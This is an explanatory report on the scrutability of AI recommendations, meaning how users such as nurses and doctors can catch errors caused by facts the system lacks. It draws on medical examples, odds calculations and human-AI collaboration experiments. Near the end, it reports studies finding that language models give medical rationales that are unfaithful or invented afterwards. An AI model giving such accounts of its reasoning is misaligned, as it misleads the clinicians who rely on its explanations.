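# Scrutability of AI recommendations: whether users can catch mistakes caused by information the system does not have

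## What scrutability means and which mistakes only the user can see

Scrutability is the degree to which users of an AI system can detect a mistaken recommendation and either tell the system or overrule it. It matters most when users have information that the system lacks. *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019) gives a medical example. A system that uses only the medical record cannot observe the patient, but a doctor can, and may see symptoms that are missing from the record. The software may then recommend the wrong thing even though it works exactly as its makers intended, and only the doctor is in a position to notice.

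The doctor in this example has private information, meaning information that helps predict the outcome and that the user has but the system does not use. It need not be secret, so a limp that everyone on the ward has seen counts if nobody has entered it into the system. If the doctor acts on this information and makes a final decision that differs from the recommendation, that is an override. Hospitals, courts, child welfare agencies and employers all use systems that recommend while a person decides. A common argument for keeping the person is that people have information the system lacks, but whether they use it well is a separate empirical question.

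### Origin of the term

Before Reiter used the word, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, applied it to user models, the records that a personalised program keeps of its user's beliefs, preferences and other attributes. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories to suit her. If it offers her an item about a Flipper film, she should be able to look up what the model holds about her interest in such films and where that information came from, perhaps her own high ratings of other films about animals. Kay's main aim was for users to feel in control. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency* (Cheverst et al., 2005) defines scrutability as the ability of users to interrogate their user model to understand the system's behaviour.

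The model describes Jane, so she is the best authority on whether it is right. A doctor checking a recommendation lacks this advantage because the claims are about somebody else.

Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest films, books or cameras, gave scrutability a more active meaning. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) list seven aims for explanations, including scrutability, which they define as allowing users to tell the system it is wrong. The other six are transparency (explaining how the system works), trust, effectiveness (helping people decide well), persuasiveness, efficiency (helping them decide faster) and satisfaction. These aims can conflict. In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments with films and cameras, personalized explanations led to worse decisions, though people may have liked them more.

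Reiter, who studies software that writes text from data and once taught Tintarev, defines scrutability as helping users detect mistakes in AI reasoning. Detecting a mistake comes before telling the system about it, and a product can support either without the other, though catching a mistake on a hospital ward requires both. A "not interested" button lets people reject a recommendation without knowing what it was based on. Conversely, in the lecture *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, Tintarev described an experiment in which participants used explanations to guess how a model had classified search results on disputed topics, and called it a study of transparency without scrutability. Participants could learn to understand the model, but the task gave them no opportunity to correct it.

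Reiter's definition also implies a test. *nlg and explainable ai* (Reiter, 2019), the blog post that grew into the paper, proposed giving people recommendations with explanations and measuring how well they detect mistakes. This is slower than asking readers whether an explanation seems helpful, and the paper leaves open whether the quicker method is reliable.

### Four ways for a recommendation to miss a fact

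The simplest case is a mistake caused by a fact that nobody recorded. For example, a patient may look grey and be sweating, but the system has only the chart, where the last readings are normal.

In other cases, the record contains the fact but the model does not use it. Reiter describes a model of lung cancer risk built only on data from Americans, few of whom grow up malnourished or in very polluted air. A woman in Delhi may have been malnourished for most of her life, and her medical record may fully document this. A model trained without such histories cannot take hers into account, but it will still estimate her risk.

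An input can also be wrong, out of date or missing. A medication list may still show a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking last month. Reiter mentions an adopted man who has no contact with his birth parents and does not know whether lung cancer runs in the family. Many models produce an answer without this information, and if the software does so by treating the blank as a "no", it may be using a false input. The man cannot supply the missing fact, but he knows it is missing, which can help anyone deciding how far to rely on the result.

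Finally, the model may have the relevant information but use it badly. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-ray images there but performed far worse elsewhere. The model had learned to recognise which X-ray machine took the picture. Mount Sinai staff used one particular machine only for high-risk patients in intensive care, so the machine predicted risk there and nowhere else. A doctor can object to this without any private information about the patient, because the choice of X-ray machine does not make people ill.

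### What an explanation can show, and to whom

In this report, an explanation is any account users receive of what a recommendation is based on. Nunes and Jannach's *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems* covers 217 studies and shows that such explanations have a long history. Early expert systems, which applied rules written by specialists, often explained an answer by printing the chain of rules that led to it. Non-experts found these traces hard to follow, and in many cases only the developers used them, for debugging.

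Later explanations take several forms, which one of Reiter's examples can illustrate. John is 67, white, a high school graduate with no family history of lung cancer, and has smoked a pack a day for 50 years. An online calculator puts his chance of developing lung cancer within six years at 6%. Feature transparency shows users which variables the calculator takes into account, such as age, smoking and family history, but not necessarily how it combines them. Feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered this particular prediction, for example how much smoking raised John's figure and how much the lack of family history lowered it. A written rationale puts some of this into sentences. Any of these explanations can be more or less faithful, depending on how well it reflects what actually produced the output. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that "It is a funny comedy" may help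 someone choose a film even though the system picked the film because people with similar tastes liked it. That sentence is useful for judging the film but not for finding the system's mistakes.

Amann and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general and explaining a single prediction. Which kind of explanation helps users catch a mistake depends on where the mistake comes from.

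| Source of the mistake | Explanation that could expose it | Who is placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fact | A complete list of inputs, from which the fact is absent | The patient, or someone who has seen the patient |
| The record holds the fact but the model does not use it | Feature transparency, which is the same for every patient | Clinicians and developers, even before the system is in use |
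| An input is wrong or out of date | The values entered for this patient | The patient, or a clinician who knows the patient |
| The model handles a fact badly | Feature attribution, or a general ranking of inputs by importance | Developers with medical advice, sometimes a clinician |

An explanation cannot include a fact that the system never received. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs the system has, so two patients with identical entries get identical attributions even if one of them has an unrecorded symptom, such as coughing blood. The explanation can reveal the omission only to someone who already knows the fact.

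Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, such as those from a biased training sample, and much less with random ones, which they attribute to noise and recording errors in medical data. They ran no experiment to test this conceptual argument, but it seems right for developers, who look for patterns across many patients. An unrecorded symptom in one patient forms no pattern, so a developer would classify the resulting error as random, while the doctor in the room would not.

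### From the list to the override

Suppose a clinic's software uses John's 6% risk to recommend routine screening, and shows his doctor the list of inputs. John mentions that he has been coughing up blood for two weeks. The doctor sees that the list doesn't include symptoms, judges that coughing up blood matters in a 67-year-old heavy smoker, and orders an urgent scan instead. The list of inputs lets the user notice what the system left out, decide whether it matters, and override the recommendation if it does.

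Each step can go wrong. The list may be unfaithful to the model or, more often, incomplete. Reiter argues that people understand a brief narrative better than a row of data, and would explain John's case using only his smoking and family history, but grants that this is not the most accurate description of how the model works. Tintarev and Masthoff likewise note that explanations cannot mention every feature because space and readers' time are limited. Both points are fair, but leaving features out makes a recommendation harder to scrutinize. When an explanation omits symptoms, the doctor cannot tell whether the model has no input for them or the writer cut them for readability.

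Users find it harder to notice what an explanation leaves out than to check what it includes, and unfamiliar terms make this even harder. Reiter showed a professor of ecology explanations from a system that classified leaves. The professor struggled with some of them because they used features that ecologists don't normally look at.

A small early study from the University of Sydney, *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, shows people getting stuck at several of these points. The researchers had built a teaching program, Tutor3, that added or removed passages of a Unix course according to each student's answers to a few profile questions. A link at the foot of the page opened an explanation, with added text in green and removed text in red. Five people worked through tasks that required them to find out what the program had changed. Three needed help to find the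 link, and one of the other two never had to look for it because a browser fault had already opened the explanation. One participant, before discovering the colours, compared versions of the page by eye and correctly identified the added text but not the removed text. Another understood the explanation but could not work out how to reach the profile and change it. A study of five people using a Unix course is weak evidence about medicine, and its tasks told participants to look for the changes, which people are seldom told to do at work. In an earlier field trial, where students were not told to look, 29% of 113 registered students explored how the program had adapted its material, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what it had included or left out.

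The remaining step is to decide whether the missing fact matters. This depends more on judgment than on the interface, and long-standing research on prediction is rather discouraging about that judgment.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the forecasts of clinicians with those of statistical formulas. He allowed for one situation in which a person should plainly ignore the formula. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare.

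The broken-leg case is persuasive partly because anyone can verify a broken leg, and its effect on an evening out is almost certain. Most of what a clinician knows beyond the record is less clear-cut, and the prediction may already reflect some of it indirectly. A doctor who raises John's risk because of a smoker's cough may be counting his smoking twice. With Bayesian reasoning, one can calculate how far a new fact should move an estimate, but few people do that at the bedside. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and are wrong more often than right when they depart from it.

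If users overrode the system only in true broken-leg cases and followed it otherwise, user and system together would do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. It is hard to check whether a hospital has achieved this, because outcomes are known only for cases in which a certain decision was taken, a problem known as selective labels. The urgent scan will show whether John has a tumour, but if the doctor sends a similar patient home, the clinic may never learn what a scan would have found.

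Users can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. John's doctor would show this bias if he or she heard about the blood and still booked the routine screening. In the same lecture, Tintarev reported experiments with Federico Cau and other colleagues in which people were right 94% of the time when the system was right, and wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong. Some of those errors may have been on hard cases that people would have got wrong without the advice, so 75% is an upper limit on the harm the advice did. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, discounting a system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Meehl's clinicians, who make many exceptions, behave in much this way, whatever their motive.

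Experimenters often measure reliance by weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from an initial estimate towards the system's:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − initial estimate)

If the doctor first puts John's risk at 20%, sees the calculator's 6% and settles on 13%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the original estimate, and 1 means the doctor adopted the calculator's figure. Neither is good or bad in itself. Keeping the original estimate is sensible if John is coughing blood but probably a mistake if the doctor only has a hunch about him, so an average weight over many patients is a poor measure of scrutability. It is more useful to compare the weight people give to sound advice with the weight they give to advice that has missed something they know.

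## When information the system lacks should change the decision

A fact the system never received justifies overriding its recommendation only if the fact would change the best course of action. That depends on how strong the fact is as evidence and how much of that evidence the system's other inputs already provide. The effect is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 10% risk, for example, means odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it.

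### One sign, three possible risks

Suppose hospital software estimates from a patient's record that the risk of serious deterioration is 10%, and the hospital starts treatment at 20%. (A 20% threshold makes sense if the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is four times the harm of treating one who doesn't.) So the software recommends no treatment. A nurse then sees that the patient is grey and sweating. Among the hospital's patients as a whole, 60% of those who deteriorate look like this beforehand, compared with 10% of those who don't, so the sign has a likelihood ratio of 6.

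The nurse can use the full ratio if the sign is independent of the record, meaning that the record doesn't help predict who looks grey, either among patients who will deteriorate or among those who won't. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a risk of 40%, and the nurse should override the recommendation.

Now suppose the record shows a fast pulse and falling blood pressure, which often go together with grey, sweaty skin. Among patients with records like this one, 60% of those who deteriorate look grey, but so do 30% of those who do not, so looking grey has a likelihood ratio of only 2. The odds become 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%, and the recommendation does not change even though the software has no input for skin colour.

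In the third case, a colleague has already entered the patient's appearance, so the software's 10% risk takes it into account. Without that entry, the odds would have been 1 to 54, a risk of under 2%. A nurse who multiplies the odds by 6 again will count the same observation twice and get a risk of 40%.

| How the software has treated the sign | Ratio the nurse should apply | Risk | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
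| It has no input for the sign, and the record is independent of it | 6 | 40% | Yes |
| It has no input for the sign, but pulse and blood pressure capture most of it | 2 | 18% | No |
| It has counted the sign | 1 | 10% | No |

Raising the odds from 1 to 9 to the threshold of 1 to 4 takes a ratio of 2.25. The nurse doesn't need to know the sign's exact ratio, only whether it is above or below 2.25, given everything in the record. The lower the software's estimate, the stronger the sign has to be. From a starting risk of 2%, the ratio would have to be more than 12, and grey skin alone would not be enough.

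The nurse sees the same patient and the same 10% in all three cases, so anyone who always gives the software the same weight will get at least one of them wrong. An explanation should show which case holds. An accurate list of inputs separates the third case from the other two. Telling the first from the second is harder, because the nurse has to judge how much the listed inputs already reflect the missing one. Feature attribution can help a little. If pulse and blood pressure have already pushed the estimate up, it probably includes part of what the nurse can see, whereas if both are normal, the grey skin is mostly new information. But no attribution gives the ratio. To measure it, the hospital would have to record skin colour for many patients, and it could then use those records to add skin colour to the model.

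### Counting shared evidence twice

Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat two sources as independent even though both draw on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects people who receive AI recommendations.

In one of their examples, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who do not. One flag raises the risk to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the risk stays near 6.5% because the second flag adds almost no information. A doctor who overlooks this correlation will treat the patient as though the risk were 83%.

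The general model represents evidence as a large pool of small, equally informative cues. The user has some of them and the system has others. Some, such as test results, are open to both, while the system cannot get at others, such as certain physical observations made in real time. The model's main quantity is the overlap coefficient:

λ = cues that both the user and the system have ÷ all cues that the system has

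At 0, everything the system has is new to the user, and at 1 nothing is. The users in the model know exactly how reliable each source is, and their only mistake is to treat the two as independent. Their expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

Here p, h and a are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the background knowledge, the user's cues and the system's cues. The second term is the penalty for overlap. A user without the system has an error of 1/(p + h).

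Suppose p and h are both 1, so that a user working alone has an error of 0.5, and the system is weak, with a precision of 0.5. With an overlap of 0.3, the system's advice lowers the user's error to about 0.45. With an overlap of 0.7, the advice raises the error to 0.51, even though the system has useful information and someone who combined the two sources correctly would have an error of 0.49. Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps such a user when the overlap λ is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if the system's precision exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 when the overlap is 0.7.

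Their paper concentrates on total error, but its equations also imply that a user who neglects correlation gives private information too little weight, because the user counts each shared cue twice and each private cue once. In the hospital, this can prevent a necessary override. Suppose a quarter of patients on the ward deteriorate, or odds of 1 to 3, and this patient's reassuring record divides the odds by 3. The nurse and the software have both read the record, and both put the risk at 10%. The nurse treats the software's estimate as an independent second opinion and divides by 3 again, reaching odds of 1 to 27. Grey skin, which the software has not taken into account, multiplies the odds by 6. This brings the nurse's estimate to only 18%, instead of the correct 40%, and the nurse leaves the patient untreated. Double counting can therefore cause a needless override when the software has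 already used the sign the nurse sees, or prevent a necessary one when both have read the same reassuring chart.

Amin and colleagues also conclude that once a system is accurate enough, it does better alone than with a user who neglects correlation, even if the user has cues that the system can never access. Only the user's mistake causes this, since a user who combined the sources correctly would always add something. The result also assumes that users never learn. The paper is purely theoretical, though it cites an experiment in which radiologists made some diagnoses worse by combining AI predictions badly with their own judgment. It suggests an interface that separates what is new to the user from what is redundant, which is close to what the nurse needs.

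### Checking the answer or checking the inputs

A well-known paper, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), argues that explanations of this kind will rarely help, because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify that the recommendation is correct. Their example is a program that judges whether a maze has a way out. If the program only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check the path quickly, accept it if it works, and spend time only on the mazes where it fails. The person and the program together can then do better than either alone, even if the program makes more mistakes than the person does.

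Unlike the path through the maze, most explanations do not let a reader check the answer. Fok and Weld describe a program that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that influenced it most, all of which are praise. The review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the program, but a reader who looks only at them cannot tell that the classification is wrong.

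Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 others there was no such gain. In the remaining three there was a gain, but there was also one when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable or unverifiable after the results were published, so the table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

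Taken literally, the argument does not cover omissions. No explanation could let the nurse verify that the patient will deteriorate, because that hasn't happened yet and depends partly on chance. But the nurse can verify whether the software took the patient's appearance into account. In the maze and the film review, the person and the program have the same material, so only the answer is left to check. When the user has information the program lacks, it can be worth checking the inputs too.

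Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can reveal a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer model that highlights a spot outside the lung. They think this seldom helps, for two reasons. The reasoning behind a wrong answer often looks plausible, and a right answer can come with bad reasoning, in which case the person still has to solve the problem from scratch. The first reason applies less to omissions. A list of sensible inputs looks plausible, but a nurse who has just seen that a patient's skin is grey may still notice that skin colour is not on the list. The second reason partly applies, because a recommendation can be right despite a missing input, as the 18% case shows. But the nurse doesn't have to start from scratch, because the 10% is still a good summary of the record and the nurse can update it.

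Many researchers call reliance appropriate if the person accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. Fok and Weld object that this makes the judgment depend on luck. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the system, given what was known at the time. The nurse who overrides the system when a patient has a 40% chance of needing treatment will treat unnecessarily 60% of the time. Judging by outcomes would count most of those overrides as mistakes, even though each was the right decision.

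### Putting a value on an explanation

If an explanation is meant to improve decisions, its value should be measurable by how much it improves them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes such a measure. The researcher specifies the possible actions and outcomes and scores each combination. The value of any piece of information is then how much it raises the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could reach, where the ideal decision-maker knows exactly how all the available information relates to outcomes.

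Guo and colleagues use this benchmark to define three quantities. The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from full information about each case. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is the observed average score of people who receive the explanation minus that of people who do not.

They also prove that an explanation has no value to the ideal decision-maker. A program computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so anyone who already has both, and knows what they imply, learns nothing more from it. Explanations can help only people who fall short of this ideal.

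The nurse falls short because they don't know what went into the 10%. Suppose the nurse sees the grey skin and thinks the software is equally likely to have no input for it (true risk 40%) or to have already counted it (true risk 10%). The average risk is 25%, above the threshold, so the nurse treats. If a needed treatment scores +4, a needless one −1 and no treatment 0, treating at a 40% risk scores 1 on average and treating at 10% scores −0.5. Treating in both situations therefore averages 0.25. With an accurate list of the software's inputs, the nurse treats only when the software has missed the sign, which averages 0.5. The list contains no information about the patient, but it improves the average score by 0.25 per patient of this kind.

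Guo and colleagues reply to Fok and Weld that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only when the explanation itself reveals the true state of affairs. Less informative signals can be more useful if they lead people to make better use of their private information, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable. The list of inputs in this example is a signal of this kind.

However, the measure is harder to apply when people have private information, because calculating the theoretical value requires all the decision-relevant information they have, and researchers usually have only what is in the dataset. Guo and colleagues suggest using people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for the missing information. If the ideal decision-maker scores higher with the recorded data plus those decisions than with the recorded data alone, people must have had information that the dataset lacks,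 and the higher score becomes the benchmark. This method is reasonable but rough, because a yes-or-no decision reveals little about the information behind it. If a nurse noticed the grey skin but didn't act on it, the decision won't show that the nurse noticed. The benchmark will then be too low, and it will miss the cases in which a better explanation might have prompted the nurse to act.

The measure gives mixed results on existing experiments. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. In a second study, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, none of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about one point. In both studies, the people and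 the model had only the review text, so neither study shows how explanations affect people who know something the model doesn't.

### Testing whether experts use information outside the data

All of this assumes that users have useful information the system lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test this using past decisions. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical and swaps the doctor's decisions about them. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the data, a swap should be as likely to reduce the number of errors as to increase it. If swaps usually increase errors, the doctor must have been using information that isn't in the data.

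They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula with nine inputs that include pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The formula has no input for blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The health record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask the patient. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The other swaps would have made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

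The same doctors were less accurate than the formula. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and still caught 97% of those who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. Alur and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not justify automating a decision, because the less accurate party may still have something to contribute.

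The doctors' extra information may have come from parts of the record that the formula ignores, rather than from the bedside. The study counted an urgent procedure in hospital as a sign that admission had been right, which could make the doctors' decisions look better than they were if admission itself makes such procedures more likely. The researchers argue that this problem is small, because different specialists decided on the procedures and the study also counted patients who were sent home and came back within 30 days.

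Identical pairs are rare once a record has more than a few inputs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace them with groups of cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if every model f of that type satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. In words, within the group the models' predictions have almost no linear relationship with what happens. If an expert's predictions do have one, the expert is adding something that those models cannot.

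People who catch an algorithm's mistakes may not have any information that it lacks. In one experiment, eight algorithms all diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 X-rays. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition, while still recognising 84% of those who did. The radiologists also had only the X-rays, so the algorithms' mistakes in these cases came from using the relevant information badly, not from lacking it.

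A further analysis of the bleeding patients shows that private information can make little difference to the overall result. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. The doctors' decisions still carried extra information within groups, but adding them to the predictions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which is within the margin of error. It may be more useful to find out where doctors add most. Under one rule the researchers examined, doctors would decide only in the group where their judgment helped most, and the algorithm would decide the other 86% of cases. Among patients who did not need hospital care, admissions would fall from 77% to 54%. But the rule would catch only 97.4% of the patients who did need it, and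 clinical guidelines call for at least 99%.

These tests can show a hospital that its doctors know something useful, but not whether a doctor should override the system's recommendation in a particular case. To decide that, the doctor has to rely on what the explanation shows about the system's inputs, so it matters whether the explanation is true.

### Why the explanation has to be faithful

An unfaithful explanation can lead the nurse to use the wrong row of the table. If a written rationale mentions the patient's appearance when appearance had no effect on the estimate, the nurse will think the software has already counted it and leave a patient with a 40% risk untreated. If the rationale leaves out an input that did affect the estimate, the nurse will count that input again.

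To help a user catch an omission, an explanation has to be faithful about which facts affected the output, though it can leave out the rest of the calculation. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. This is true of mazes, because anyone can check a path against the maze, however the program found it. But the nurse has nothing at the bedside to check a statement about what the software took into account. Guo and colleagues regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for explanations to improve understanding. The random highlights support this view for average accuracy, but catching an omission is a narrower task. The main exception to the need for faithfulness is a user who can get the list of inputs elsewhere. The nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score are public, so a doctor who knows them needs no explanation to see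 that blood thinners are missing.

Language models make this harder. In a fixed formula, each input has a known role. A language model can receive a nurse's note, mention it in its rationale, and still give the answer it would have given without the note. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested how closely the medical rationales of several commercial models matched what drove their answers. When the researchers removed steps from the written reasoning, only a small fraction proved individually necessary for the answer, and removing a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. They could not entirely rule out that their method of masking steps affected the results. In another test, models that acknowledged a misleading hint were no less likely to follow it. Readers are not well placed to notice such problems. Doctors saw some differences in quality between the models' explanations,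 but lay participants rated them all about equally good.

A user cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the answer, by checking whether the answer is right or by asking for it again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), an evaluation on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, found that consistent answers, and agreement on an answer, can hide reasoning that differs or that the model made up afterwards. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that ordinary grading misses this because a checklist can show that a rationale is complete and medically correct, but not that it led to the answer. To find that out, someone has to change the input or the reasoning and see what happens to the output.

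Exam questions normally contain every fact needed to answer them, so these studies do not deal with omissions directly. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) comes closer. It evaluates written explanations of predictions made when whole categories of patient data are missing, including claims in the explanations about the value of obtaining those data. It builds on a method by Javadov and colleagues, who removed and restored one type of input and compared the change in a model's behaviour with the model's own account of how much it relied on that input. A hospital could test its own software the same way by adding "grey and sweating" to test records and checking whether the estimates change.

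### Whether validated accuracy makes explanations unnecessary

Some argue that a system's recommendations don't need to be scrutable if they are accurate enough. A hospital can measure how reliable a system is by comparing thousands of its past recommendations with what happened, without anyone understanding how it works. If the system is more accurate than the doctors, it makes sense to follow it, and an explanation mainly gives them reasons to depart from it. Meehl's warning that clinicians find too many exceptions supports this view.

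Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept much of the objection. They agree that testing can establish accuracy without transparency, and they do not claim that transparency is necessary or that it should always outweigh a gain in accuracy. They argue that transparency has its own value because it lets doctors engage critically with a recommendation, as they would with a colleague's opinion. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that the patient's ethnic group has a higher genetic risk of a certain disease, and changes the plan. In another case, the doctor might find that the system has made a rare mistake about ethnicity and reject its advice. With an opaque system, the doctor must either stick to a judgment that is probably worse or abandon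 it without knowing what was wrong with it.

Lim and colleagues also consider an easier alternative, in which a second AI system writes a plausible justification for whatever the first one recommends. They compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to defend every decision. The speeches would be convincing whether or not the decisions were right, so a listener would learn little from them. A true explanation at least shows the reasoning of a system with a proven record. They grant that engaging with an explanation takes time, which emergency doctors often lack.

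The reply works best when the system has detected something the doctor missed. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, a doctor who deferred to the system in the ethnicity example would have given the same treatment. Omissions answer the objection more directly, because validated accuracy is an average over patients with similar records. Suppose the software gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk and exactly 100 of them deteriorate, so it passes the test perfectly. If the sign is independent of the record, 60 of those 100 patients looked grey beforehand, and so did 90 of the other 900. The 150 grey patients therefore had a 40% risk, and the software recommended no treatment for any of them. A larger validation study using the same records would not reveal the problem, because the records do not include skin colour.

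Users need much less than full transparency to catch mistakes caused by missing information. Even if nobody can follow the calculations inside a neural network, its makers can publish an accurate list of its inputs, and a nurse who knows the patient can check what the list leaves out. The opacity of neural networks is therefore a stronger objection to detailed accounts of a model's reasoning than to a plain list of its inputs.

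It still has some force there, because users may act on omissions that do not matter. If nurses treat all 150 grey patients, they help 60 and needlessly treat 90. This is clearly worthwhile if each needed treatment does four times as much good as a needless one does harm. But if pulse and blood pressure already capture most of the information in skin colour, as in the 18% case, 330 of the 1,000 patients will look grey and only 60 of them will deteriorate. Treating all 330 does 240 units of good and 270 of harm, so nurses who overrode the software every time they noticed that skin colour was missing from the list would do better to follow it.

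## Laboratory experiments in which participants know more than the model

The nurse in the hospital example has to treat the same 10% estimate differently depending on what the software has already taken into account. Experiments can measure whether people do this. The researcher builds a model, hides some facts from it, shows those facts to the participants and works out what an ideal forecaster would have answered in each case. A hospital can rarely work out that ideal answer, because nobody has measured how much a patient's grey skin should have changed the estimate.

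### The same weight for every forecast

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people make an error the researchers call naïve advice weighting. Someone who receives an algorithm's forecast tends to settle somewhere between it and their own, moving toward the algorithm's by about the same proportion whether or not they have useful private information.

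They tested the idea online by asking participants to forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Demand depended on two features of each product, A and B:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + random noise

Participants could see both features, but the algorithm used only A. Its forecast was in effect 131 + 1.6A, as if B were zero, so it was almost right when B was small and much too low when B was large. The table shows the calculation for two products, using an imaginary participant who always moves halfway from their own forecast to the algorithm's (a weight on advice of 0.5).

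| | Product with A = 50, B = 100 | Product with A = 50, B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Expected demand | 286 | 214 |
| Participant's own guess | 280 | 230 |
| Final forecast, halfway between the two | 245.5 | 220.5 |
| Error of the final forecast | 40.5 too low | 6.5 too high |

When B is 100, the participant's guess is off by only 6 units. Going halfway to the algorithm's forecast raises the error to 40.5, which loses half the benefit of knowing the decisive fact. When B is 4, the algorithm is off by only 3 units and the participant by 16. Going halfway then improves on the participant's guess but is still worse than accepting the algorithm's forecast. Participants who always go halfway therefore rely on the algorithm too much for the first product and too little for the second.

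Choosing a better constant does not solve the problem. If a participant's own guesses are as likely to be too high as too low, the weight on advice that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = h² ÷ (h² + m²)

where h is the typical size of the participant's error and m is the size of the algorithm's. Suppose h is 12, roughly the typical error of the two guesses in the table. The best weight is then about 0.02 when the algorithm misses by 75 and 0.94 when it misses by 3. A participant who has to use one weight for an equal mix of such products does best with 0.05, and even then has a typical error of 11.7, compared with 8.6 for someone who adjusts the weight to each product. That is 36% more error, although the participant has chosen the best possible constant.

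In an experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm's prediction when their private information was valuable and moved too far from it when that information was not.

The result helps explain why people with useful private information so often fail to improve on an algorithm, a pattern that *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls a paradox. Meehl and his colleagues had warned that clinicians depart from formulas too often. Constant weighting implies that people also depart too little in the cases that matter most. Constant weighting doesn't require a general trust or distrust of algorithms, so training people to trust the algorithm more or less would only replace one kind of error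 with the other.

### Telling people what the algorithm uses

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues added feature transparency by telling participants which features the algorithm used. Prediction error fell by 25%.

A participant who doesn't know what information the algorithm uses has trouble interpreting a disagreement with it. If the algorithm forecasts 211 and the participant thinks 280, the algorithm may have missed something, or the participant may have misjudged the effect of A. A participant who knows that the algorithm ignores B has good reason to expect demand above 211 when B is 100, and reason to stay close to 211 when B is 4.

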